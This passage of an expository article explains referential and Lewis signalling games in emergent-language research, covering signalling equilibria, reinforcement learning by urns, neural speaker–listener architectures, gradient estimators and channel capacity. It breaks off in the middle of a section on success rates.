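# Referential games as a testbed for emergent language: what they measure and what they leave out

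## How one round of a referential game works

A referential game is a cooperative task for two players. The speaker sees an object and sends a message about it, and the listener reads the message and has to pick the same object out of several. In the version that computer scientists and linguists study today, both players are artificial neural networks, called agents. The symbols they exchange mean nothing at the start, and the networks learn by playing many thousands of rounds. The game descends from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), a survey of roughly ten years of this work, reports that games of Lewis's type are by far the most common task in the field, which is known as "emergent communication" or "emergent language".

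Researchers use the game to ask whether agents that begin without any language will invent one because they need it. If two networks start out doing no better than chance and end up winning nearly every round, they have developed a working code, meaning a mapping from objects to messages that serves them both. Their wins don't show whether that code resembles a human language.

### The steps of a round

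The four objects are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. They vary on two attributes, colour and shape, each with two values. A message has two symbols. The first is always *a* or *b* and the second is always *c* or *d*, so the speaker's four possible messages are *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*.

1. The program that runs the game draws a target at random, say the blue circle, and shows it to the speaker.
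2. The speaker sends a message, say *bc*.
3. The program shows the listener the candidates, which are the target and one or more wrong alternatives, known as distractors.
4. The listener chooses one of the candidates.
5. If the choice is the target, both players receive a reward of 1. If not, both receive 0.

The program shuffles the candidates, because otherwise the listener could learn that the target always comes first and ignore the message. Both players receive the same reward, so neither gains by misleading the other. Words like "sees" and "chooses" are shorthand. A network takes in a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each symbol or each candidate.

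Designs differ in what the speaker knows. In the game above, it sees only the target. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes an early neural version in which both players see the same two photographs and the speaker is told which one is the target. A speaker that sees the distractor only has to convey how the target differs from it. It can get by with two symbols that mean something like "the brighter one" and "the darker one", and never needs a name for anything. Some of the agents in the paper settled on just two symbols for photographs of 463 kinds of object and still won 99% of rounds.

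There is also a variant without candidates, the reconstruction game, in which the listener must rebuild the target's attributes from the message alone.

This description assumes agents trained from scratch, with no exposure to human language before the first round. Their initial weights are random, so the speaker's first messages are arbitrary and the listener's first choices are guesses. When a guess is right, training adjusts both networks to make the same message and the same choice slightly more likely the next time that object comes up. In the standard set-up, the only feedback is whether the listener found the target, so any meaning the message *bc* acquires comes from this process.

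### Lists of attributes and images

An experimenter can present the blue circle to a network as symbols or as pixels. Symbolic input is a list of attribute values. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, gave each possible value its own slot in the list and put a 1 in the slots that apply and a 0 in the rest. With slots in the order red, blue, circle, square, the red circle becomes 1010 and the blue circle 0110. Pixel input is an image. In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (2020), for example, each image is 30 by 30 pixels and shows one flat circle, square or triangle, which is red, green or blue and either small or big.

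The choice between symbolic and pixel input affects what a result can show. With symbolic input, the experimenter has already divided the world into colour and shape, and the network only has to pass that division on. With pixel input, no single value stands for "blue". The network must learn from hundreds of pixels that the pictures vary in colour and shape, and it might instead use some other feature that happens to distinguish them. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, ran the same game on both forms. They first used everyday concepts described by 573 yes-or-no attributes (has a tail, is black, has wheels), then rendered images of coloured solids, with networks that had no earlier training in recognising objects.

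### Two codes with the same score

Suppose now that training has gone well, and that two pairs of agents have each settled on a code for the four objects.

| Object | Compositional code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | *ac* | *ac* |
| Red square | *ad* | *bd* |
| Blue circle | *bc* | *bc* |
| Blue square | *bd* | *ad* |

In the compositional code, parts of the message stand for parts of the meaning. The symbol *a* means red, *b* means blue, *c* means circle and *d* means square. Human languages work broadly like this, since someone who knows the words and the rules for combining them can work out what a combination means. A holistic code gives each object its own message, which the players have to learn as a whole.

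Both pairs win every round. Each code assigns a different message to each of the four objects, so a listener that knows the code can always identify the target among any distractors. An observer could not tell the two pairs apart from their scores alone. However, the speaker and listener must share a code. If a speaker with the compositional code played with a listener with the holistic one, and all four objects were candidates, they would succeed on the two circles and fail on the two squares.

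The holistic code in the table is less disorderly than its name suggests. Its second symbol still marks shape, with *c* for circles and *d* for squares. But the players use *a* as the first symbol for both the red circle and the blue square, which share neither colour nor shape, so *a* has no meaning of its own. It indicates red before *c* and blue before *d*.

A code in which no part of any message has a constant meaning requires more than four objects. There are only three ways to split four objects into two pairs: by colour, by shape, or crosswise, with the red circle and the blue square on one side. If every object needs its own message, the two symbols must mark two different splits, so at least one symbol will mark colour or shape.

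Ren and colleagues count the possible codes for the same small world, with boxes in place of squares. Four objects and four messages allow 4⁴ = 256 codes. In 232 of these, at least two objects share a message. The remaining 24 are unambiguous, and 8 of those are compositional (2 × 2 × 2, because colour can come first or second, and red and circle can each take either of two symbols). Ren and colleagues call the other 16 holistic, meaning unambiguous but not fully systematic. The game rewards all 24 equally.

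Compositional codes make up a much smaller share of the unambiguous ones as the number of objects grows. Suppose there are 64 objects, defined by two attributes with eight values each, and messages consist of two symbols from a set of eight. Ren and colleagues' formulas then give about 3.3 billion compositional codes among roughly 10⁸⁹ unambiguous ones. If agents picked an unambiguous code at random, they would in practice never pick a compositional one. Networks do not pick at random, and they may learn some codes more readily than others. But if a compositional code appears, something other than the need to win must have favoured it.

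It matters which code the agents use, partly because they may encounter new objects. Suppose they have seen only three of the objects, and the target is now the blue square. With the compositional code, the speaker can take *b* from the blue circle and *d* from the red square and send *bd*, and the listener can decode it the same way. With the holistic code, the same reasoning also produces *bd*, but that message already means red square.

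The other reason is that a compositional code can leave the players less to learn, although this doesn't show in the toy world, where four objects require either four whole messages or four symbol meanings. With eight colours and five shapes, the players would have to learn 40 messages under a holistic code but only 13 symbol meanings under a compositional one.

Networks can arrive at compositional codes in practice. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) gives an example from a related game in which the listener has to name the target's shape and colour. The speaker sent "0 3" for every blue circle, whether the circle was dashed, dotted, filled or solid. The 0 in first position meant circle, and the 3 in second position meant blue. Each digit's meaning depended on its position, so "3 0" meant a red triangle.

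### Reading a success rate

A listener that ignores the message and guesses at random wins an average of one round in N, where N is the number of candidates. Any score has to be compared with this chance level, which is 50% with two candidates, 20% with five, and 5% with twenty.

The image experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues show how much the number of candidate images matters. The agents reached 93.7% accuracy on the training images when the listener chose among 20 images, and 93.2% when it chose between two. Despite the similar accuracy, the agents used 1,068 different messages in the 20-image game and only 13 in the two-image game.

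Agents can score far above chance with a code that leaves out half of the objects' attributes. In the four-object example, the speaker might report only colour, while the listener chooses between the target and one distractor drawn at random from the other three objects. Two times in three, the distractor has the other colour, so the listener can identify the target. Otherwise the listener must guess. The agents therefore succeed 2/3 + 1/6 of the time, or about 83%, without being able to mention shape. With all four objects as candidates, the same code would succeed only half the time.

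Something similar happened in another of the 2018 games, which had two candidates, five colours and five shapes. The agents won 90.4% of training rounds using only five messages, one for each colour. A listener that knows only the target's colour should do almost exactly as well, winning about 90% of rounds, because the distractor shares that colour about one time in five and the listener can guess correctly in half of those rounds. This kind of shortcut works less well when there are more distractors or when the distractors resemble the target.

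### Why researchers run these games

The oldest motive is to model how human language evolved. No record survives of the communication systems that came between animal signals and full languages. In *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) point out that laboratory experiments with people can fill only part of this gap, because they cannot reproduce large populations or very long timescales. Simulations can include both. A researcher can give simulated agents a need to communicate, add one condition at a time, such as a larger community or a new generation of learners, and observe which features of human language appear. In the studies that Rita and colleagues review, agents in simple referential games communicate successfully, but their codes lack core properties of human languages, so the need to refer to things does not seem to be enough by itself.

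A recent example is the work of Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, who let ten agents meet in pairs and take either role. After two million rounds the agents won between 96% and 100% of the time on four collections of colours and images, with two to ten candidates. The more interesting result came from a comparison in which half of the agents always spoke and the other half always listened. On photographs of celebrities this divided population still won 89% of rounds, but two speakers faced with the same scene used the same symbol only 14% of the time, against 83% when every agent played both roles. The listeners had in effect learned each speaker's private code. For someone who wants to explain how a community comes to share a language, the success rate would have been a poor guide here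 too. (Messages in this study were single symbols, so it does not bear on compositional structure.)

Other researchers want to build agents that can coordinate with each other and eventually with people. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni shared this aim, and argued that a system trained on a fixed body of text learns which words go together but misses that people use words to get things done with others. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, describes a shift in the field from the origin of language towards this practical goal. The argument is weaker than it was in 2016, because models trained on text now converse so well, but it still applies where agents must work out signals for a task that no existing text describes.

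The remaining motive is to understand neural networks themselves. People readily separate a picture into things and properties, and they can recombine those properties to describe a thing they have never seen. It is hard to tell whether and when a network does anything similar by looking inside it, because its internal states are large arrays of numbers. In a referential game, the network has to express what it has extracted from the picture in a few discrete symbols, which a researcher can inspect. If the same symbol turns up for every red object and for no others, the network has formed a concept of red that it can reuse.

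Bailey and colleagues observe that large language models are of little help with this question because they have already absorbed enormous amounts of compositional text. If such a model produces a structured code, the structure may come from its training data. Agents trained from scratch have seen no such text. They also need little computing power. Most of the interesting recent results come from models with fewer than six million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which an ordinary desktop computer can train.

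## Lewis's signalling game and what changed when neural networks took it over

Lewis came to the game through an argument about whether words get their meanings by convention. Most people would say they do, since English speakers could have called dogs "cats". The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that conventions are agreements, and that nobody ever agreed on the meanings of words. The first speakers could not have, because they would have needed a language to negotiate in. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis set out to describe a kind of convention that people can arrive at without any agreement.

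Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination of choices would suit everybody. For example, in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes, and one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back, although the opposite rule would have worked almost as well. Lewis calls such a regularity a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided that the others do.

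A convention can arise without anyone proposing it. As Lepore and Stone explain in *David Lewis on Convention*, people who face a coordination problem for the first time do whatever occurs to them, and sometimes their choices happen to match. Each success sets a precedent, which leads people to expect the same thing next time. Eventually these expectations become firm enough to count as a convention.

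### The sexton's lanterns

Lewis treated communication as a coordination problem of a particular kind. The standard example comes from the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere cannot see this, but has to prepare the defences. The sexton hangs one lantern in the church tower for a land attack and two for a sea attack. (Lewis also has a third case, which the guide to NetLogo's *Signaling Game*, a teaching simulation, includes: no lantern if the troops are not coming.)

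In the game's terms, the route of the attack is the state, which neither player controls. The lanterns are the signal, which the speaker sends after seeing the state. The defence is the act, which the listener chooses after seeing the signal. Each state has a correct act, and both players benefit when the listener performs it. In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) point out that Lewis also assumed rational players and common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the situation, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

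Suppose that land and sea attacks are equally likely, and that the right defence is worth 1 to both players and the wrong one 0. The sexton and Revere each have four possible strategies. The table shows the average payoff for every combination.

| Sexton's strategy | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land | Revere: always defend land | Revere: always defend sea |
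|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two if by land, one if by sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one lantern | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two lanterns | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Lewis used the term "signalling systems" for the two combinations of strategies with a payoff of 1. Both are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Exchanging the two signals in both players' strategies turns one system into the other and leaves the payoff unchanged. This symmetry makes the meaning of the lanterns conventional.

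The table has four more equilibria, in which the sexton always hangs the same number of lanterns and Revere always prepares the same defence. These are called pooling equilibria because both states share one signal. The lanterns carry no information, so Revere has no reason to look at them, and the sexton has no reason to vary them while Revere isn't looking. The other combinations with a payoff of ½ are not equilibria. For example, if the sexton always hangs one lantern but Revere follows the usual code, the sexton can double the payoff by hanging two lanterns for a sea attack.

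With three states (A, B and C), three signals (0, 1 and 2) and three acts, the players can also get stuck between complete pooling and a signalling system. For example, the speaker may send either 0 or 2 in state A, but always send 1 in states B and C. The listener responds to 0 and 2 with the act for A, and on receiving 1 guesses between the acts for B and C. The players always succeed in state A and succeed half the time in each of B and C, so the average payoff is (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3. If the listener favours B over C, the gain in B cancels the loss in C. The average payoff would be 1/3 under complete pooling and 1 under any of the six signalling systems.

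This is partial pooling. Reserving signal 2 for state C would fix it, but only if the speaker and listener change together. If only the speaker changes, the listener still responds to 2 with the act for A, and the speaker loses the chance of a lucky guess. If only the listener changes, responding to 2 with the act for C will always be wrong, because the speaker sends 2 only in state A. So they can fail to reach the best code even though their interests coincide completely.

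### Signalling without rational players

The lantern story shows what a signalling convention is once people have one. It doesn't answer Quine, because Revere and the sexton settle their code in advance. Lewis's explanation of how conventions begin relies on people forming expectations about each other, and on some choices being more natural than others. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked what would happen without either. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), as Planer and Godfrey-Smith recount, Skyrms dropped rational choice and common knowledge and showed that natural selection could produce the same signalling systems.

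Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, a draft of a book that came out in 2010, illustrates this with a large population of speakers and another of listeners, each following a fixed strategy. Strategies that earn more than average become more common, through either reproduction or imitation. The equation for this process, known as the replicator dynamics, is

dp(S)/dt = p(S) [U(S) − U],

where p(S) is the share of the population that uses strategy S, U(S) is the average payoff to that strategy, and U is the average payoff in the population.

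The equation is simpler without the pooling strategies. Let p be the share of speakers who hang one lantern for land and two for sea, and q the share of listeners who read the lanterns that way. These speakers succeed with probability q, and speakers with the opposite code succeed with probability 1 − q, so the equation reduces to dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1). If 60% of listeners use the first code, speakers who use it will multiply, which in turn makes listeners who use it more successful. The two codes can balance exactly, but the slightest deviation can tip the balance. Almost every starting point leads to one signalling system or the other, without anyone in the population choosing it.

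The published version of *Signals* adds the pooling strategies. Evolution still leads to signalling when the two states are equally likely, because the pooling equilibria are unstable, but it can end in pooling when one state is more likely than the other. In the lantern example, if land and sea attacks are equally likely, Revere benefits from following even a slight tendency of the sexton to hang two lanterns more often for sea. But if nine attacks in ten come by land, two lanterns must be more than nine times as likely in a sea attack as in a land attack before a sea defence is the better choice. A weaker tendency doesn't change Revere's best response, so selection doesn't strengthen it.

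An evolving population can also get stuck in partial pooling, where two events share a signal or two signals stand for the same event. *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) shows that this can happen under the replicator dynamics.

### What simple learners achieve

Trial and error by two individuals can replace natural selection, and it is closer to how neural agents learn. The Philosophers' Magazine retells the sexton's story in these terms. Suppose the British attack many times and the lanterns have no meaning yet. The sexton has a land urn and a sea urn, each containing a one-lantern ball and a two-lantern ball. For each attack, the sexton draws a ball from the urn for that type of attack and hangs the number of lanterns it shows. Revere has an urn for each signal, each containing a land ball and a sea ball, and chooses the defence in the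 same way. Both players then put their balls back. If the defence was right, each also adds another ball of the type they drew.

At first they succeed half the time. If the first attack comes by sea, the sexton happens to hang one lantern and Revere happens to defend the sea, each gains an extra ball, and their chance of success in the next round rises to 37/72, or about 51.4%. Their chance is now higher for sea attacks (11/18) but lower for land attacks (5/12), because both are more likely to associate one lantern with the sea. In a land attack, two lanterns now lead to the right defence half the time and one lantern only a third of the time, so the sexton will tend to collect more two-lantern balls in the land urn.

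In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved that if the two states are equally likely, the share of successful rounds under this process approaches 1 with probability 1. The players are equally likely to settle on either of the two signalling systems.

The hard part of the proof is ruling out pooling. Of all the sexton's balls, let a be the share that are one-lantern balls in the land urn and b the share that are two-lantern balls in that urn, and let c and d be the corresponding shares for the sea urn. The quantity Q = ad − bc is zero when both urns have the same mixture, so that the lanterns carry no information about the route. Argiento and colleagues showed that once chance moves Q away from zero, reinforcement tends to push it further in the same direction, until the players approach a signalling system.

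This guarantee does not extend to larger games. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the urn scheme for a million rounds per run. With two states, the players usually exceeded 99.9% success. With three states, 9.6% of runs failed to reach a signalling system, and every failure Barrett observed ended in partial pooling, with a success rate of about 2/3. The failure rate was 21.9% with four states and 59.4% with eight. Longer runs made little difference. In a smaller batch of four-state runs, 19% were still failing after 100 million rounds.

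*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) explains these failures mathematically. It represents the final code as a set of links between states and signals. A state with several signals has synonyms, and a signal shared by several states is a bottleneck. The paper proves that no link can connect a state that has synonyms to a signal that is a bottleneck, and that any code meeting this condition has some chance of emerging. Partial pooling meets it because state A has the synonyms, while B and C share the bottleneck.

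Barrett's three-state simulations did worse when the states had unequal probabilities. The table compares the results of 100 runs for each distribution with how well a listener could do by ignoring the signals and always assuming the most common state.

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs that reached a signalling system | Success rates of the other runs | Success without signals |
|---|---|---|---|
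| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 92% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | 80% or 60% | 60% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 90% or 80% | 80% |

Barrett observes that success rates never settled below one half, and conjectures that the players always develop a more or less efficient language. The last column gives some reason to doubt this, because with the most uneven distribution, 37 of the 100 runs ended at a success rate of about 80%, which players can reach without communicating.

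Two changes made runs more likely to succeed. In a batch of 200 runs, adding one spare signal reduced the failure rate for three states from about 12% to 1.5%, and adding two reduced it to zero, though some states ended up with synonyms. Removing a ball after each failure, as well as adding one after each success, raised the success rate of four-state runs from 78.1% to 99.2%. But the same rule did badly with eight states, where a smaller penalty worked better. So whether a code emerges depends on details of the learning rule as well as on the players' common interest.

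There is some evidence that people face similar difficulties. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) had small groups play signalling games. The groups quickly developed conventions in the simplest case, but clear conventions were less likely when there were more than two states or the states had unequal probabilities, as the theory had predicted.

### From coordination to information

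Skyrms also changed how researchers describe a successful signal. Lewis described it in terms of what the players do and expect. Skyrms measures how far the signal changes probabilities, using a formula from information theory:

information in a signal = Σ P(state | signal) log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)].

Here P(state) is the probability of a state before the signal, P(state | signal) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all states. In the sexton's signalling system, one lantern raises the probability of a land attack from ½ to 1, so it carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Under pooling, the signal carries no information. In the three-state example of partial pooling, signals 0 and 2 identify state A and carry about 1.58 bits each, while signal 1 leaves B and C equally likely and carries about 0.58 bits.

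These amounts don't specify what a signal is about, so Skyrms also records the change in each state's probability separately. Signal 1 rules out A and raises the probabilities of B and C by the same factor, so its content is roughly "B or C". Skyrms's *The flow of information in signaling games* presents this as a generalisation of the philosophical idea of a proposition, which picks out some possibilities and excludes the rest. A signal can also carry information about the act the listener will perform, which Skyrms measures in the same way.

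However, a signal can carry full information and still be useless. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, but Revere reads them the other way round. The lanterns perfectly predict both the route and Revere's defence, but the defence is always wrong. Skyrms solves this problem by counting information as successfully transmitted when the listener acts as someone who knew the state would act. This definition needs no assumptions about what the players intend, but it does need acts and payoffs.

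Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, argue that the emphasis moved from coordination to information. By their count, "coordination" appears 138 times in Lewis's book and 7 times in Skyrms's 2010 book, while "information" appears 11 times in Lewis's and 358 times in Skyrms's. These counts somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Lewis was writing about conventions in general, including which side of the road to drive on, so "coordination" was bound to come up often. Skyrms planned a chapter on teamwork and described signals as both informing action and coordinating it. Still, the counts fit the later work, in which many models treated meaning as a mapping between signals and things.

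Planer and Godfrey-Smith see Lewis's approach as complementary to that of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon asked what kind of channel a willing sender and receiver would need. Lewis assumed the channel existed and asked why anyone would want to send or receive messages.

The difference matters because acts can determine what signals mean. Skyrms describes a game with three states but only two signals and two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1, and act 2 is right in state 3. In state 2, act 1 has a payoff of 1 − e and act 2 has a payoff of e, where e is between 0 and 1. The best code uses one signal for states 1 and 2 if e is less than ½, and one signal for states 2 and 3 if e is greater than ½. The signals divide the same states differently only because the acts have different values.

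### What the neural version changes

The referential game that neural networks play keeps Lewis's common interest and his initially meaningless signals. It changes most of the rest.

| | Lewis's game | Neural referential game |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker sees | One of a few unrelated states | An object with several attributes |
| What the speaker sends | A single signal with no parts | Usually a sequence of symbols |
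| What the listener does | An act with consequences in the world | A choice among candidates |
| What the players earn | Payoffs that can vary with the act and the state | Usually 1 for the target and 0 for anything else |
| How a code arises | Rational choice and precedent, or in later versions evolution and simple learning | Gradual adjustment of the networks' weights |

When objects have attributes, researchers can ask whether a code has structure and can test the agents on a new object. In Lewis's theory, the red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square are just four states, and every unambiguous code for them is a signalling system, whether or not it is compositional. A speaker who learns with urns needs a separate urn for every state. The urn for a blue square contains only its starting balls until a blue square appears, so experience with blue circles and red squares doesn't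 help. A neural network uses many of the same weights for all its inputs, so what it learns about one object can improve or worsen how it handles another.

Before neural networks took over the game, Barrett's 2006 paper had already included a model in which the players developed signals of more than one term, with a simple grammar based on the order of the terms. But a signal with several parts need not be compositional. LaCroix, in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, argues that syntax alone cannot make signals compositional in a signalling game. A listener with a separate urn for every sequence could respond correctly to *ac* and *bc* without treating the shared *c* as meaningful. Planer and Godfrey-Smith likewise hold that structure counts only if it affects how the players produce and interpret signs. They reserve "syntax" for systems in which signs share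 parts, the order of the parts matters, and a general rule connects that order to meaning. Agents in the neural game can build such a system, but they may not do so.

The listener's role also changed, though less obviously. In Lewis's example, Revere's defence affects the battle. Lepore and Stone note that a single lantern could therefore mean "prepare the land defences" just as well as "the British are coming by land". In a referential game, the equivalent instruction is only "pick the blue circle", and the choice affects nothing but the score. Zubek and colleagues count this focus on describing things among the assumptions that hold the field back.

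Unlike in Skyrms's example with e, the acts in a referential game also do not determine which differences between states matter. The distractors partly determine this instead, because the speaker only has to convey what sets the target apart from them. In Lewis's terms, the agents that named only the colour of each coloured shape were pooling all the shapes of that colour.

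## The agents, the channel and the training signal

Neural agents use neural networks instead of the urns that the sexton and Revere used. The 2018 system by Lazaridou and colleagues is an example of how these agents play a round, and later systems have kept its main parts.

### From the target to the listener's choice

1. The speaker's encoder converts the target into a vector, here a list of 50 numbers. For a list of attributes, the encoder is a single layer. For an image, it is an eight-layer convolutional network, which scans the picture for local patterns.
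2. A recurrent network, which handles a sequence one item at a time and carries a running memory, turns this vector into a message. At each step it gives every symbol a probability, and the program draws one symbol accordingly. That symbol feeds into the next step. The message ends at a special stop symbol or at the maximum length.
3. The listener's own recurrent network reads the message symbol by symbol. Its final memory is a vector z, also of 50 numbers.
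4. The listener's encoder converts each candidate into a vector of the same length.
5. The listener scores each candidate by taking the dot product of its vector with z, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The program turns the scores into probabilities and draws the listener's choice from them.
6. Both agents receive a reward of 1 or 0.

If uᵢ is the vector for candidate i, the formula in step 5 is

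P(candidate i) = exp(z · uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(z · uⱼ).

Suppose each vector has only two entries. The first is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The listener reads *bc* and computes z = (1, 2). The blue circle scores 3, the red circle 1, the blue square −1 and the red square −3, which gives probabilities of about 86%, 12%, 2% and 0.2%. In a real network, the entries rarely have such clear meanings. The agents share no weights, so the speaker's vector for a blue circle need not resemble the listener's.

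Emergent communication researchers still use this design, and now often take it from a software toolkit. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) does this, and describes its version as about as "vanilla" as any in the literature. The handbook chapter by Rita and colleagues recommends such basic networks because the architecture usually matters less than the task, the data and the training objective.

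### The training objective

For one round, Lazaridou and colleagues' agents maximise

R(t′) × [Σₗ log p(mₗ | m₁ … mₗ₋₁, u) + log p(t′ | z, U)] + entropy terms.

Here t′ is the candidate the listener chose, and R(t′) is the reward. The sum is the log-probability the speaker assigned to its message, one symbol mₗ at a time, given the target's vector u. The next term is the log-probability the listener assigned to its choice, given z and the set U of candidate vectors. Training makes that message and that choice more likely after a win. If the agents lose, R is zero, so only the entropy terms remain.

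Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads probability across its possible choices. Two equally likely symbols have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 split has about 0.08 bits. A small reward for entropy keeps the agents experimenting, so that a speaker doesn't settle on one message before trying others that might work better.

The logarithms come from a short derivation. Let π(m) be the probability that the speaker sends message m for a given object, and R(m) the average reward that follows. The speaker's expected reward is J = Σ π(m) R(m). Its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, is Σ R(m) ∇π(m). Since ∇π(m) = π(m) ∇log π(m), this equals

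∇J = Σ π(m) R(m) ∇log π(m),

which is the average of R(m) ∇log π(m) over the messages that the speaker actually sends. The program can therefore estimate the gradient by playing rounds, without knowing how the listener turns messages into choices. This method is called REINFORCE.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. For example, a speaker might send *bc* or *bd* with equal probability for the blue circle, when only *bc* wins. The network has a raw score that raises the probability of *bc*, and the true slope of the expected reward with respect to that score is 0.25. A round with *bc* gives an estimate of 0.5, and a round with *bd* gives 0. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward in the batch, from each reward. With a baseline of 0.5, the estimates become 0.5 × 0.5 for *bc* and −0.5 × −0.5 for *bd*, so every round gives exactly 0.25. In real games some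 noise remains, but a baseline reduces it without distorting the average.

### Getting a gradient past discrete symbols

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the final error to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter it. This requires every step in between to respond smoothly to small changes, but the speaker's choice of symbol does not. If the speaker's probability for *b* rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the speaker will nearly always send the same symbol, and the listener's error stays the same. At some point the symbol changes and the error jumps. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so backpropagation cannot use the listener's error to work out which way to adjust the speaker's weights.

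REINFORCE avoids this problem by using only the reward. Its gradient estimates are noisy, and the noise grows with the number of possible messages. A single reward also covers the whole message, so if a five-symbol message succeeds, all five symbols become more likely, including any that made no difference. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, add that the listener is also learning, so the reward the speaker can expect for a given message changes during training. They also argue that REINFORCE wastes information, because the listener is a network whose gradients the program could calculate.

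Their alternative uses the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the random draw of a symbol with a smooth calculation. The program takes the log-probability of each symbol, adds random noise gₖ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and computes

wₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ).

The symbol with the largest wₖ is a sample from the original probabilities. A lower temperature τ puts more of the weight on that symbol. For example, if two symbols have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and noise of 0.2 and 0.9, their weights are about 0.43 and 0.57 at τ = 1, and 0.05 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1.

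A blend such as 0.43 of *a* and 0.57 of *b* lets gradients through, but it can also carry far more information than a discrete symbol. When Havrylov and Titov trained agents on blends and tested them on discrete symbols, success fell by up to 20%. The "straight-through" version avoids this mismatch between training and testing. The speaker sends only the symbol with the largest weight, and the program uses the blend only to calculate the gradient.

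That gradient is biased, or wrong even on average, because it is computed for a message the listener never received. In Havrylov and Titov's game, the listener had to pick the right photograph out of 128, and the speaker had 10,000 symbols. The bias did little harm there. After 400 updates, the estimated direction was almost always less than 90 degrees from the true one, so following it still reduced the error. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as the straight-through method and ended with lower success. It did better only when messages were one symbol long, perhaps because noise matters less when there are fewer messages to explore.

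Wang and Bui (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Beyond ReinMax*, which tests current methods on autoencoders (networks that compress an input and rebuild it). ReinMax, a newer method related to the straight-through method, has less bias, but in one of their comparisons its estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the plain straight-through method.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches, and the toolkit *EGG* (2019) supports all three schemes in the table.

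| Scheme | Speaker learns from | Listener learns from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE for both | The reward | The reward | Noisy estimates for both agents |
| Hybrid | The reward or the listener's loss | Backpropagation | Noisy estimates for the speaker |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Backpropagation through the message | Backpropagation | Biased gradient for the speaker |

*Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) calls the Gumbel-softmax the field's default method. Rita and colleagues' handbook chapter points out a drawback for anyone modelling the origin of language. The method passes the listener's exact error back to the speaker, as if the two were mentally connected, but people who misunderstand each other don't have this access.

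### How many messages the agents can send

Channel capacity is the number of different messages available. In the four-object world, the speaker chooses one of two symbols in each of two positions, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 messages, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits, exactly enough to distinguish four equally likely objects. In general, V symbols and a fixed length L give Vᴸ messages. If shorter messages are also allowed, the total is the sum of the counts for each length, so two symbols and a maximum length of two give 2 + 4 = 6 messages.

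A channel can have enough capacity for a holistic code but too little for a compositional one. If 40 objects combine eight colours with five shapes, and each message is two symbols from a set of seven, the speaker has 49 messages, enough to give every object its own. But it cannot reserve one position for colour, because seven symbols can't distinguish eight colours. An eighth symbol raises the number of messages to 64 and lets the speaker use one position for colour and the other for shape.

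Agents often leave most of the channel unused. Lazaridou and colleagues gave their speaker 100 symbols and let it send messages of up to two symbols, which allowed more than 10,000 messages for 363 everyday concepts. The speaker used 31 messages, an average of one for nearly 12 concepts, and the agents still won 92.0% of rounds with five candidates. When the maximum length rose to five and then ten symbols, the agents used 293 and 355 messages and won 98.2% and 98.5% of rounds.

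The extra length helped even though the shorter channel had ample capacity. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that ambiguous codes are common and fairly successful, so agents find one early and have trouble abandoning it. They compare this to partial pooling, and took the idea of allowing more messages from Skyrms. Barrett's simple learners had also benefited from a spare signal.

### What the candidates require

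A short calculation shows why a few messages can go so far. Suppose the speaker uses k messages equally often, the program draws the distractors at random, and the listener guesses among the candidates that fit the message. With N candidates, the success rate is

(k/N) × [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᴺ].

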